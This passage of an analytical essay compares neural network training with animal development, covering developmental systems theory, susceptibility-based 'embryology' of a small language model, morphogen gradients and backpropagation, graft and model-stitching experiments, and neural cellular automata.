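These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Training plays the role of evolution in that it is when information about the world enters the system. As a process of change in one individual, training is closer to development, and the embryologist's method of following the individual from its beginning still makes sense. Mitchell and Cheney's account strengthens the argument about regularities, which concerns the source of the information, because an embryo uses information already selected over its ancestors' history, while a network has to extract its own.

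### The genome as one resource among several

Developmental systems theory, a position in the philosophy of biology, challenges the other premise, that an organism starts from a specification in its genome. *Developmental Systems Theory* (Griffiths and Hochman, 2015) connects it with the embryologist Conrad Waddington, who wanted to know how genes lead to traits and contrasted this with a genetics that only correlated the two. According to the theory, genes are one resource among many. An animal also inherits the contents of the egg, chemical marks on its DNA, and often a nest, a habitat and parental care. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* counts any such factor as inherited if each generation passes it on or reproduces it.

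The biologist Paul Weiss thought it unscientific to attribute part of a trait to genes and the rest to environment. *The Organism as a System* recounts his comparison with a gas, whose volume depends on the ratio of its temperature to its pressure. Nobody would attribute some of the cubic centimeters to temperature and the rest to pressure.

If the theory is right, a network inherits its architecture, code and dataset, and the habits of the engineers who train it, since these mostly come from earlier projects. There may also be no single correct choice of which one is the genome. *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* describes two options from an early paper on developmental systems by Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. One can treat every resource as information, or choose one resource as the source of information and treat the rest as background conditions, but nothing in principle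 favors one choice over another. The same article defends the biologists who chose DNA, because they were studying evolution and DNA passes between generations with little change. By that standard, training code is again a good candidate, but so is a dataset that many projects reuse.

*From computers to cultivation* makes clear that the theory does not imply that every resource matters equally. The theory's critics reply that genes are unusually specific causes, an argument that *What is Causal Specificity About* examines. A cause is specific in this sense if changing it in many ways produces many different effects, as with a radio's tuning dial but not its on-off switch. Incubation temperature determines whether some reptiles become male or female, whereas changes to a DNA sequence can alter an animal in a great many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Developmental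 Biology* leaves open whether this specificity gives DNA a privileged status.

The deer mouse experiment changed the upbringing but kept the genes, and the burrows stayed the same. The equivalent for a network is to keep the architecture, code and random seed but train it on Chinese text instead of English. This changes nearly everything the model can do, while changing only the seed usually matters much less. A network's specific information comes mainly from its training data. In vertebrates, as Kerstjens and colleagues note, the basic wiring of the brain forms before birth and in near isolation from the outside world, so the information for it must already be in the fertilized egg.

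Developmental systems theory can accommodate this contrast because it allows resources to have different roles, but it rules out the idea that organisms have an inheritance and networks have none. Organisms and networks still differ in where the specific information is located and when it arrives, which is enough to conclude that the two kinds of regularity need different explanations. Mitchell and Cheney reach a similar compromise. They are willing to count the genome and the egg together as the inherited model, but maintain that the genome has a distinctive role as that model's compressed store.

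### Pretrained weights as an inheritance

Developers commonly make a new model by fine-tuning a pretrained one, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The new model starts with everything the pretrained one learned, rather than with random weights.

An animal inherits much less than a fine-tuned network does. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, observes that the animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps, and that the results disappear when the generation dies. Human culture is a partial exception. Zador adds that a fine-tuned network usually receives all or most of its predecessor's connections, while an animal receives only what fits in the genome. This bottleneck may favor general wiring rules over details, which would explain why the brain's visual and auditory areas have such similar wiring.

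A fine-tuned network inherits less information than its file size suggests. Wang rounded the pretrained weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, to 4 bits each, and then adapted the model to recognize paraphrases by removing some of its connections. It scored 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.90 without the rounding. At 2 bits, the score fell to 0.81. But even at 4 bits, the new model receives a separate value for every connection, and a mammal's genome could not supply that many values for its brain. The new model also starts as a copy of the finished network, whereas an animal has to grow its parents' form again from a single cell.

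Pretrained weights are therefore inherited, but they are not much like a genome. Two models fine-tuned from the same weights can share a structure because of common ancestry, as two mice do. The argument that networks need a different explanation applies only to networks that started from separate random weights. Anyone who finds the same circuit in several fine-tuned models should check whether the models came from the same pretrained weights before concluding that training tends to produce it.

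## Whether a trained network has a body plan

If networks that start from different random weights share a layout, it must have formed anew in each. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that such a layout exists in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They followed a small language model through training and reported that a "body plan" took shape. Three more models, trained from other seeds, ended up with much the same layout.

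### Body plans in animals

Animals in the same phylum, one of the main divisions of the animal kingdom, usually share the axes and parts that make up a body plan. Vertebrates, for example, share a nerve cord along the back, blocks of muscle, a head with eyes and ears, a trunk with a heart, liver and kidneys, and a tail. Zeng and Irie (2026) write in *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* that each phylum has kept its basic anatomy since the early Cambrian, over 500 million years ago.

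In most animals the parts lie along one axis from head to tail (anterior to posterior) and another from back to belly (dorsal to ventral). The Hox genes, which encode a family of transcription factors, give each stretch of the head-to-tail axis its identity. Hrycaj and Wellik (2016), in *Hox genes and evolution*, explain that in both flies and mice, the order of these genes on the chromosome matches the order of the body regions where they are active. Changing the genes changes the layout, so mice in which none of the three Hox10 genes works grow ribs on the vertebrae of the lower back, which normally have none. *HOX gene complement and expression in the planarian Schmidtea mediterranea* mentions flies whose Hox mutations give them legs in place of antennae.

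The concept of a body plan is imprecise. Zeng and Irie admit that biologists often define a body plan as what a phylum shares, and a phylum as the animals that share a body plan. When the body plan forms is also uncertain. In the "hourglass" model, embryos of different species in a phylum resemble each other most midway through development, when the body plan forms. But in echinoderms, the group that includes starfish, the most similar stage comes during gastrulation, before the five-part body becomes visible.

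A body plan usually means an arrangement of body parts that many otherwise different species share and that depends on inherited genes acting early in development. A network has no such inheritance, so the claim that it has a body plan has to rest on how its parts are arranged and how widely other networks share that arrangement.

### From weights to a plotted point

The model in the embryology study is a transformer with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. It trained for 50,000 updates on part of the Pile, a public collection of text.

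The study measures susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced. A susceptibility describes how a part of the network, here one attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. Nobody has to retrain the model to find out. Baker and colleagues proved that the response equals a covariance, which researchers can estimate by making small changes to the existing weights. For a head C, a context x and a next token y,

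χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Here L is the overall loss and ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token. The remaining term, φ_C, is the change in overall loss when the weights of head C move away from the checkpoint and all other weights stay fixed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint.
2. Sample many sets of weights near it. The sampling program combines gradient steps, random noise and a pull back toward the checkpoint, so it rarely visits weights with a much higher loss.
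3. For one head and one token, calculate how φ_C and ℓ_xy − L vary together across the samples, and reverse the sign.
4. Repeat for all 16 heads, which gives each token in its context a list of 16 numbers.
5. Do this for 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 text collections, and put the 16 heads on a common scale.

Suppose three samples raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the token's loss, relative to the overall loss, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is about 0.0007, so the susceptibility is about −0.0007. Changes to the head that hurt the model overall also make this token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive susceptibility means that harmful changes to the head make the token more likely, so the head seems to make it less likely. They call this suppression. The analysis subtracts each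 head's average, so a token counts as expressed or suppressed relative to a typical token.

Susceptibilities correlate very weakly with the loss on each token, so they carry information that simpler measures miss. However, Baker and colleagues say that it is poorly understood how the sampler's settings affect the estimates. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that a susceptibility averages over weights near one checkpoint and does not record what the network does when training continues. Any account of development therefore comes from comparing checkpoints.

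Wang and colleagues drew the snapshots with UMAP, a program that compresses many dimensions into two or three and is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbors. Biologists often apply it to the gene activity of single cells. In the study's analogy, a token in its context corresponds to a cell, and the token's 16 susceptibilities correspond to the cell's gene activity. The four plots come from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, the ends of training stages that earlier work had identified from the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's effective complexity.

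### The serpent and its fin

In the final plot, the points form a long, thin shape that Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent". Each color marks a kind of token, such as numbers, word endings or spaces. The shape is longest along the first principal component, the direction in which the 16-number lists vary most. This direction accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. Tokens that most heads express lie toward the "posterior" end, and those that most heads suppress lie toward the "anterior" end. Baker and colleagues had linked the same direction to word boundaries, because the heads broadly express word starts and suppress word endings.

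The serpent also thickens from back to belly, along the second component. At step 9,000, the colors were not sorted in this direction. By step 17,500, induction tokens, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, had gathered on the belly side, opposite the word endings. Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between these steps. The induction circuit formed in the same period. Its heads express induction tokens while the other heads tend to suppress them, which separates these tokens from the rest.

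That event was already known, but the "spacing fin", a cluster of spaces, newlines and similar tokens, was new. It had separated from the body by step 9,000 and later reattached, first near the tail and then further forward. Tokens further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spacing tokens, up to 665 long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to count these tokens, but they have not found the mechanism.

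All four seeds produced a serpent with similar stripes and a fin, although the heads responsible differed between seeds. In the table, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, with both layers and heads numbered from 0.

| Seed | Heads that attend to the previous token | Induction heads | Did the fin first separate from the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 | No |
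| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 | No |

### Whether the serpent is an anatomy

The points in the serpent are pieces of text. The network's parts, its attention heads, appear only as the 16 coordinates. Even for a real embryo, a UMAP plot of gene activity shows which cells are similar, not where they are in the body, so it doesn't show the body plan.

Wang and colleagues would answer that the specialization of the heads determines how the tokens are arranged, and there is good evidence for this. The underlying table has a row for each token and a column for each head, so every direction among the tokens corresponds to a pattern across the heads. Baker and colleagues used the second component to identify the induction circuit in all four seeds. The plot therefore contains information about the network's parts, but it shows which heads respond together, not how they are laid out.

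The agreement between seeds is also less surprising than it sounds, because the method does not depend on which head does which job. Heads in the same layer are numbered arbitrarily and have no positions, and the distance between two lists of 16 numbers stays the same if both lists are reordered in the same way. If heads 1:0 and 1:6 traded roles, the distances UMAP uses would therefore not change. An animal's anatomy, by contrast, would change if its heart and kidneys traded places.

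The axes need similar caution. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions of decreasing variance in any table of numbers, so a long axis and a short one are to be expected, though what lies along them may be a discovery. The first component mostly reflects a response common to all heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a larger model, Pythia-14M, removed this shared response before looking for clusters because it would otherwise have obscured the distinctions between tokens. This shared response probably dominated at step 900 because the heads had not yet specialized. In an embryo, by contrast, genes active along the head-to-tail axis determine what forms where.

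UMAP is controversial in biology. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors before and after compression to two dimensions. The average dissimilarity between the two sets was above 0.7, where 1 means no neighbors in common. They also built a program that forces data into the shape of an elephant and found that it preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP did.

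*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced those scores but objected that they measure only distances. When a cell's type was predicted from its neighbors in the plot, the predictions were right over 90% of the time with UMAP and less than 62% with the elephant. UMAP often replaces a cell's exact neighbors with other cells of the same type. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances, and Lause and colleagues recommend using them only to form hypotheses, which should then be checked in the original data.

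Wang and colleagues did much of this checking. They varied the number of neighbors that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. The thickening is secure because it also appears in the second principal component, without UMAP. The evidence for the fin is weaker. It disappears in a plot of the first three components, which hold 98.4% of the variance, so the information that sets it apart must lie in the remaining 1.6%. The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens do change with the number of spaces before them, so the model treats long runs of spaces differently, but the fin shape is a product of the UMAP plot.

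The lines that mark the serpent's axes are also doubtful. To draw them, the team fitted UMAP to the real data, then used it to map artificial points created along each component. When Chari and Pachter did something similar with evenly scattered points, the result took on a false structure resembling the cell data.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the fin may depend on their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It has only 5,000 tokens and often leaves spaces as separate tokens, and spacing is the most common kind of token in some of the computer code they used. They also warn against reading too much into the serpent's geometry, and say it is still an open question whether the plots would be useful for larger models.

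### Likeness without a plan

The four models had the same architecture, tokenizer and source of text, and differed only in their seeds. They are more like a few animals from one laboratory strain than a phylum, since vertebrates alone include sharks, frogs and people. The models' agreement shows that the result does not depend on one lucky seed, but not whether a body plan caused the result.

Gordon and colleagues give a reason to expect the agreement without one. They write a token's list of susceptibilities as a sum over patterns in the text,

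χ_xy = Σ s_m(xy) χ_m − χ̄,

where m runs over the patterns and χ̄ is a constant. The number s_m(xy) measures how far pattern m explains why y follows x, and it depends only on the text. The term χ_m is the model's response to that pattern. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will therefore have similar susceptibilities in any model. What a model must learn is to tell the patterns apart, and models trained on the same text have the same patterns to learn.

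In Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters of this kind. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains variable names after a multiplication sign. The same groups of tokens stayed together in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. These models vary more than four copies of one design, but all of them were trained on the Pile, and Gordon and colleagues attribute the clusters to structure in the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) removed the spacing fin by editing the training text, and grew a similar fin from closing brackets in the same way.

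Architecture partly determines where components form. Induction heads depend on an earlier layer, so in a two-layer model they have to be in the second. In deeper models they can form in more places. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that connect an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as "lamb" to "marinated". Across seeds of Pythia-14M, this ability developed along a similar course during training, but the layer with the most important heads varied. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token began to form around step 1,000 in every seed of the same model. In these cases the timing was more regular than the location, which fits poorly with the idea of a body plan, since a body plan mainly specifies location.

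Architecture may matter less for behavior. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases of behavior in three architectures, and they suggest that the task of predicting the next token may be the largest, perhaps decisive, cause.

When similar features evolve separately, as echolocation did in dolphins and bats, biologists call it convergent evolution. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* applies this idea to features that recur across networks. Convergence fits the four serpents better than a body plan does. Wang and colleagues call the shared organization "to some degree a universal consequence of the architecture and the data distribution". That explanation doesn't involve a plan, so the term "body plan" adds little to it beyond a name for the likeness.

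### An experiment to separate the explanations

A network could still have something like a plan if a structure that forms early determines where later structures go. Research on snakes suggests how to test this. Hox10 genes stop ribs from forming in mice, yet snakes have ribs where these genes are active. When researchers put a snake Hoxa10 gene into mice, it still blocked ribs, so the change had to be in something that responds to the gene. As Hrycaj and Wellik recount, it was in an enhancer that no longer responded to the Hox10 proteins.

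The equivalent for networks is to combine the early structure from one run with the data from another. A researcher could train one model on prose and another on computer code, with the same architecture and tokenizer, then switch their data at an early checkpoint. For comparison, other models would train only on prose or only on code. If data and architecture alone determine the layout, each switched model should end up with the layout typical of its new data. If an early plan also matters, each should keep fitting new material into the layout typical of its first data long after the switch.

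The test should use patterns that occur only in the new data, since a model might otherwise reuse what it learned before. It should also compare the distances between tokens in all 16 dimensions, without UMAP, and try the switch at several points in training.

A second experiment would keep the data the same and disturb the network's early structure. Starting from one checkpoint, a researcher could swap the weights of two heads in one copy, make random changes of the same size in another, leave a third unchanged, and continue training all three. The two heads would have to be in different layers, because swapping heads within a layer only renumbers them. If the usual layout returned in every copy, data and architecture would be sufficient to produce it. The early structure would be acting as a plan if only the swap caused a lasting, predictable rearrangement, as a Hox mutation does when it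 gives a fly legs in place of antennae.

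## One global loss and many local cell signals

An early structure in an embryo can determine where later ones form because nearby cells respond to the signals it releases. In a neural network, training adjusts every weight to reduce a single loss. Reasoning about neighbors and signals that works for embryos may therefore fail for networks.

### How a cell's surroundings determine its fate

In the late 1960s, the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked how cells that start out alike could form different regions in the right order. He illustrated the problem with the blue, white and red bands of the French flag. In his solution, a source at one end of a tissue releases a morphogen, which spreads and decays, and each cell responds to the concentration at its own position.

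If the morphogen diffuses at a constant rate D and breaks down at a constant rate k, its concentration falls off exponentially, as *Scaling of morphogenetic patterns in reaction-diffusion systems* explains. At distance x from the source,

C(x) = C₀ · exp(−x/λ), with λ = √(D/k).

Here C₀ is the concentration at the source, and λ is the distance over which it falls to about 37%. Suppose that λ is 100 micrometers, and that cells turn blue where the concentration is above 0.5 C₀, white where it is between 0.5 and 0.2 C₀, and red where it is lower. The boundaries then lie at

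100 × ln(1/0.5) ≈ 69 micrometers and 100 × ln(1/0.2) ≈ 161 micrometers.

A cell 80 micrometers from the source turns white regardless of what happens at the far end of the tissue. The model has no step for checking whether the finished flag is right.

Fruit flies have a gradient of this kind in the protein Bicoid, which is most concentrated at the head end of the early embryo. *A Two-Dimensional Simulation Model of the Bicoid Gradient in Drosophila* puts its λ at 92 micrometers, which agrees with measurements. But fixed thresholds alone would make the fly's layout unreliable. In the flag example, a 10% increase in C₀ would move both boundaries by 100 × ln 1.1 ≈ 9.5 micrometers. *Getting the Measure of Positional Information* (Jaeger and Martinez-Arias, 2009) reports that the error in the Bicoid gradient is about twice the error in the boundary of *hunchback*, a gene that Bicoid switches on.

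The extra precision comes from other genes. Bicoid also activates two genes that repress *hunchback*, so an embryo with more Bicoid has more repression too. In mutants that lack both repressors, the boundary varies as much as one would expect from Bicoid alone. Many boundaries also shift after they first form, so they don't stay at a fixed concentration. Biologists still disagree about how such gradients arise. Athilingam, Nelanuthala and colleagues (2024) found in *Long-range formation of the Bicoid gradient requires multiple dynamic modes* that Bicoid diffuses faster in some parts of the embryo than in others. These findings complicate Wolpert's model, but each nucleus still responds to the molecules around it, not to a measurement of the whole embryo.

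Cells can also specialize without a gradient, through lateral inhibition. Delta is a protein on a cell's surface that activates another protein, Notch, on the cells it touches. Active Notch reduces a cell's own production of Delta. *Stochastic Simulation of Pattern Formation in Growing Tissue* gives a standard pair of equations:

nᵢ′ = F(⟨d⟩ᵢ) − nᵢ

dᵢ′ = c · (G(nᵢ) − dᵢ)

For cell i, nᵢ is the level of Notch, dᵢ is the level of Delta, and ⟨d⟩ᵢ is the average Delta of the surrounding cells. A prime marks a rate of change, c is a constant, F is an increasing function and G a decreasing one. If one cell starts with slightly more Delta than its neighbor, the neighbor's Notch rises and its Delta falls. The first cell then receives less Delta, so its own Notch falls and its Delta rises further. *Mathematical modeling of Notch dynamics in Drosophila neural development* describes how this feedback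 turns slight differences between similar cells in the fruit fly into different fates. Cells that keep producing Delta become neural cells, and the cells around them become skin.

### How the overall error reaches a weight

Backpropagation, the method that computes the gradient in a network, uses a different kind of information. Consider a network with two weights in a row. The first multiplies the input x by w to give h = w·x, and the second multiplies h by v to give the output f = v·w·x. Let y be the correct answer and let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(f − y)². The program starts at the output and works backward:

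1. A small increase in f changes the loss at the rate f − y.
2. A small increase in h changes f at the rate v, so it changes the loss at the rate (f − y)·v.
3. A small increase in w changes h at the rate x, so it changes the loss at the rate (f − y)·v·x.

The last expression is the gradient for w. As an example, suppose two networks both have x = 1, w = 0.5 and y = 3, and differ only in v. For simplicity, only w changes, with a learning rate of 0.1.

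| | v = 2 | v = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 1 | −1 |
| Error f − y | −2 | −4 |
| Gradient for w | −4 | +8 |
| New value of w | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Loss before and after | 2 → 0.72 | 8 → 2.88 |

In both networks, w starts at the same value and multiplies the same input, but it moves in opposite directions because a weight in another layer has a different sign in each. If w had moved to 0.9 in the second network as well, the loss would have risen from 8 to 11.52. In the flag model, by contrast, whether a cell turns blue or white does not depend on how distant cells would respond to the result.

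Backpropagation is also local, in the sense that each layer passes its result only to the layer before it. The update to w needs just two numbers, x and (f − y)·v, both available at that weight. The second number measures the effect of a small change in h on the final error. By contrast, a morphogen's concentration reflects the distance from a source, and a cell's Notch activity reflects the state of its neighbors. Biologists know of no molecule whose concentration measures how much a small change in one cell would improve the finished body.

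Specialization in a network can nevertheless look like lateral inhibition. If two attention heads could do the same job and one of them reduces the error, the factor f − y shrinks, and so does the gradient that would have moved the other head toward that job. But Delta inhibits only adjacent cells, whereas a head can have this effect on any part of the network that would correct the same error, including parts in other layers. A researcher who took the biological term literally would be wrong to look for the effect only among neighboring components.

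Cells also do things that weights cannot. They divide, and the daughters start with the parent's genes and much of its state, while the number of weights in ordinary training stays fixed. Cells move and tissues bend, whereas a weight has no shape and stays at one place in a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on developmental biology lists three ways a sheet of cells can fold inward to form a branch: some cells narrow at one end, one sheet grows faster than another, or compression makes the sheet buckle. Nearly every cell carries the whole genome, so the right signals can make it take on a role it would not otherwise have had, while a weight is a single number with no alternative roles for a signal to switch on.

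### Grafts in embryos and in networks

These differences should show up when an experimenter moves a part from one individual to another. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold published the original Organizer graft, which used two species of newt, one of them unpigmented (Martinez Arias and Steventon, 2018, *On the nature and function of organizers*). They took tissue from the lip of the blastopore, the opening where cells move inward during gastrulation, and grafted it onto the opposite side of an embryo of the other species. The difference in color showed which cells came from the graft. A second body axis formed, and most of it, including its nervous system, came from the host (Dawid, 2004, *Organizing the Vertebrate Embryo*). Host cells that would have become gut or belly skin became brain or somites instead.

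This change of fate is called embryonic induction. It depends as much on the host cells' competence, or ability to respond, as on the graft. For example, Martinez Arias and Steventon describe a mouse tissue that can induce head structures in a chick embryo but not in another mouse embryo.

*A blastoporal organizer in a ctenophore* (Kremnyov, Lebedeva and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of graft in comb jellies, probably the first lineage to split from all other animals. Of 67 embryos that received tissue from the blastopore lip, 28 grew a complete second mouth and pharynx. None of the 49 that received tissue from the side of the embryo did. Dyes showed that the new pharynx contained host cells as well as donor cells. Another ten embryos grew a mouth-like structure made only of donor cells, which Kremnyov and colleagues count as failed induction. When grafted into sea anemone embryos,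 the lip tissue switched on a pharynx gene in 11 of 70. Comb jellies lack this gene, so the cells that responded must have been the host's.

The best-known counterpart in networks is model stitching. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how a researcher connects the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, typically freezes both, and trains only a small joining layer. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work by Csiszárik and colleagues, who used this method to match networks with different starting weights surprisingly well, even with a very simple joining layer. The networks seem to have represented much the same information, but with different combinations of numbers for a given feature.

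Stitching shows that two parts are compatible, but it can't show induction, because the frozen layers never change their role. The joining layer also has to learn its task from a loss. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) warns that a poorly trained joining layer can easily disrupt the whole network.

Transplants without a joining layer have had mixed results. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes moving single blocks of layers from a model trained on simple stories into models trained on computer code, then testing how well the models' internal activity matched human brain recordings. Only 2 of 360 comparisons showed a detectable difference from the unaltered model. The blocks may still have carried information, since each had to work with a host that used different coordinates.

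A transplant within one training run worked much better. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) transplanted a single attention head from a late checkpoint into the same place at an earlier one, where the model was doing worse than chance on a test. Without further training, this closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the two checkpoints, depending on the model's size. Their shared history probably kept the checkpoints' coordinates similar.

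The closest match to the Organizer graft is an experiment by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained a 12-layer model on 100 million words of English and identified its induction circuit, which included four induction heads and two heads that attend to the previous token. They copied these heads into a model with random weights, with or without the donor's first layer, and then trained that model on 30 million other words. The table shows how much of the donor's perplexity advantage over a random start each graft recovered. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

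| Heads copied from the donor | Without the first layer | With the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads | 31% | 64% |
| Four induction heads | 19% | 39% |
| All six | 15% | 79% |
| Six randomly chosen heads | −12% | 37% |

The heads depend on the first layer because it adds a constant signal at every position, which the previous-token heads need to work. Fittschen and colleagues also wrote a similar circuit by hand, without copying any weights, and it recovered 102% of the advantage. The benefit therefore came from what the circuit does, not from any knowledge of English.

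The transplant succeeded, but it is not evidence of induction in the embryologist's sense. The grafted heads seem to have performed the task themselves, like the donor cells in the failed comb jelly grafts. The donor's advantage also shrank once models with random starting weights had formed their own induction circuits. An Organizer graft, by contrast, gives an animal a second body axis that it would never otherwise have grown.

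The host's weights do respond to a graft if training continues, since the gradient for w depends on v no matter where v came from. But they change in whatever way reduces the loss, whereas the Organizer's signals act on any competent tissue, even when the result is a conjoined twin. An experimenter could test whether the loss governs the response by grafting an induction circuit into a network, freezing it, and training the network on text in which copying earlier sequences never helps. If it does, other parts of the network should come to cancel the circuit's output or be unaffected by it.

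### Whether embryos also correct toward a whole form

There is good evidence that embryos have some overall correction, which the contrast so far has left out. *Deciphering animal development through proteomics* recounts that Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each formed a complete organism of half the normal size. This result conflicted with Wilhelm Roux's late nineteenth-century view that cell division distributed inherited elements unequally and thereby determined each cell's fate.

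The simple flag model can't explain Driesch's result. A tissue 200 micrometers long has room for all three colors, with boundaries at 69 and 161 micrometers. In a tissue half as long with the same gradient, the white region would extend to the end and there would be no red.

Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, go further and describe the growth of form as movement toward a target. Salamanders can regrow a limb from any point at which it was cut. Tadpoles with scrambled faces ("Picasso" tadpoles) rearrange them into normal frog faces. Flatworms lose their heads when exposed to barium, a chemical they don't meet in the wild, and then grow new heads that resist it. Hartl and colleagues suggest that in such cases cells may collectively compare the present form with a target and act to reduce the difference. They also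 draw a parallel with AI systems. If they are right, embryos and networks both reduce an overall error.

A return to the normal form is strong evidence of feedback but weaker evidence of a comparison with a target. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without comparing its position with anything. The fly genes that sharpen the *hunchback* boundary behave similarly. In the models that Jaeger and Martinez-Arias discuss, embryos that start with different amounts of Bicoid converge on similar gene activity because of how the genes regulate one another. Even Hartl and colleagues think that cells act locally, probably in response to chemical, mechanical and electrical cues, so an error in the overall form can affect a cell only through its surroundings. Training a neural network, by contrast, involves computing how much each weight contributed to the error.

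The contrast is also weaker for networks whose learning rules don't use backpropagation. A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. For the weight w in the earlier example, the change would be proportional to x·h = 1 × 0.5, whether v is 2 or −2. A network that learned only in this way would be much more like a tissue, because each weight would change in response to local signals alone.

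Other alternatives to backpropagation still rely on a global score. REINFORCE, for example, tries random variations and makes those that led to a better score more likely. It needs no backward pass, but one number for the whole system still determines how each part changes. The difference from embryos therefore applies to networks that learn from a global score, with or without backpropagation, but not to all neural networks.

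### When a global loss finds the local rules

A global loss can also produce a system that then grows through local interactions. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev and colleagues trained a grid of cells to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four represent its color and opacity, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so they can act like chemical signals. At each step, a small network with about 8,000 parameters updates a cell using its own numbers and those of the cells directly around it. Every cell uses the same network, which Mordvintsev and colleagues compare to a genome.

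The small network is trained with a global loss. The training program lets the grid grow for 64 to 96 steps, compares the result with the whole target picture, and backpropagates the error through all the steps to adjust the network, which all the cells share. After training, the grid grows without being compared with the target.

The first rules grew the right picture, but many were unstable if they kept running. Some pictures died out and others never stopped growing. Mordvintsev and colleagues then started some of the training from pictures that had already grown, and later from damaged ones. The resulting rules could rebuild missing parts, even after kinds of damage not used in training.

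In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) studied eight models of this kind, each of which grew a lizard of about 500 living cells. Each cell's numbers kept fluctuating after the lizard was complete. Blocking small changes in cells far from a wound made the lizard recover less well. Repair therefore involved distant cells, although each cell responded only to its immediate neighbors.

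These lizards return to their normal form even though nothing compares them with the target picture while they heal, so regeneration does not require such a comparison. The training program made the comparison earlier, while it was searching for the rule. Real animals could work the same way, with natural selection in place of the training program, but the lizards show only that this is possible.

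Deshpande and colleagues applied the method to a more realistic model of tissue in *Engineering morphogenesis of cell clusters with differentiable programming* (2024). Their simulated cells divide, and each has a gene network that responds only to local conditions. The team set a goal for the whole cluster and used gradient descent to find gene networks that achieved it. Because a cell either divides or does not, division cannot be differentiated directly, so they used REINFORCE to estimate gradients for it.

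In both systems, the search for a rule corresponds to evolution, and growth under that rule corresponds to development. Mitchell and Cheney make a similar division in their account of the genome, but leave open how evolution's way of assigning credit differs from backpropagation. Ordinary language model training has no separate phase of growth under a local rule. Backpropagation adjusts the final network's weights directly, so the global loss affects each part and not only a rule for building parts.

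### Inferences that depend on local signals

An embryologist can often predict what a cell will become from where it is. *Patterning principles of morphogen gradients* describes experiments from the 1960s in which researchers rotated and swapped pieces of insect skin. They found that the cells held a value for their position along an axis, and that this value affected the direction in which hairs grew. Attention heads in the same layer have no such positions, so nobody can predict a head's role from the heads numbered next to it. A better prediction would have to account for the remaining error and the weights elsewhere in the network.

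A specialized part of a network is unlikely to keep its role when moved, unlike a committed cell after a graft. The cell carries its genome and a record of past signals, while a head carries only its weights, whose effect depends on the coordinates that other layers use. In the experiment by Fittschen and colleagues, the six heads went into the same positions they had occupied in the donor, but they recovered only 15% of the advantage without the donor's first layer.

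The difference also affects where researchers should look for side effects. An intervention in an embryo mainly affects the tissue that its signals can reach, directly or through other cells. During training, a change to one head can alter the gradients for any part of the network that helps correct the same error, so a researcher who adds or removes a structure early in training has to check the whole network.

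The signals that normally build one body axis in an embryo can also build a useless second one, so embryologists don't assume that a structure benefits the animal just because signals produced it. With a neural network, there is more reason to suspect that a structure helped reduce the loss when it formed. This is only a starting assumption, because a structure can also be a by-product of some other change, or can outlast its usefulness.

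## Who chooses the order of experience

People choose the examples in each batch, and whether a structure reduces the loss depends on those examples. Animals have more influence over what they experience. A toddler crawls toward a toy, and a mouse's retina produces its own patterns of activity before the eyes open. The order in which a child learns things may therefore depend on what the child can do at each age, while the order in which a network learns them may depend on what engineers showed it first. When a network passes through stages, researchers need to check whether the stages came from the network or from the data schedule.

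### How engineers order a network's data

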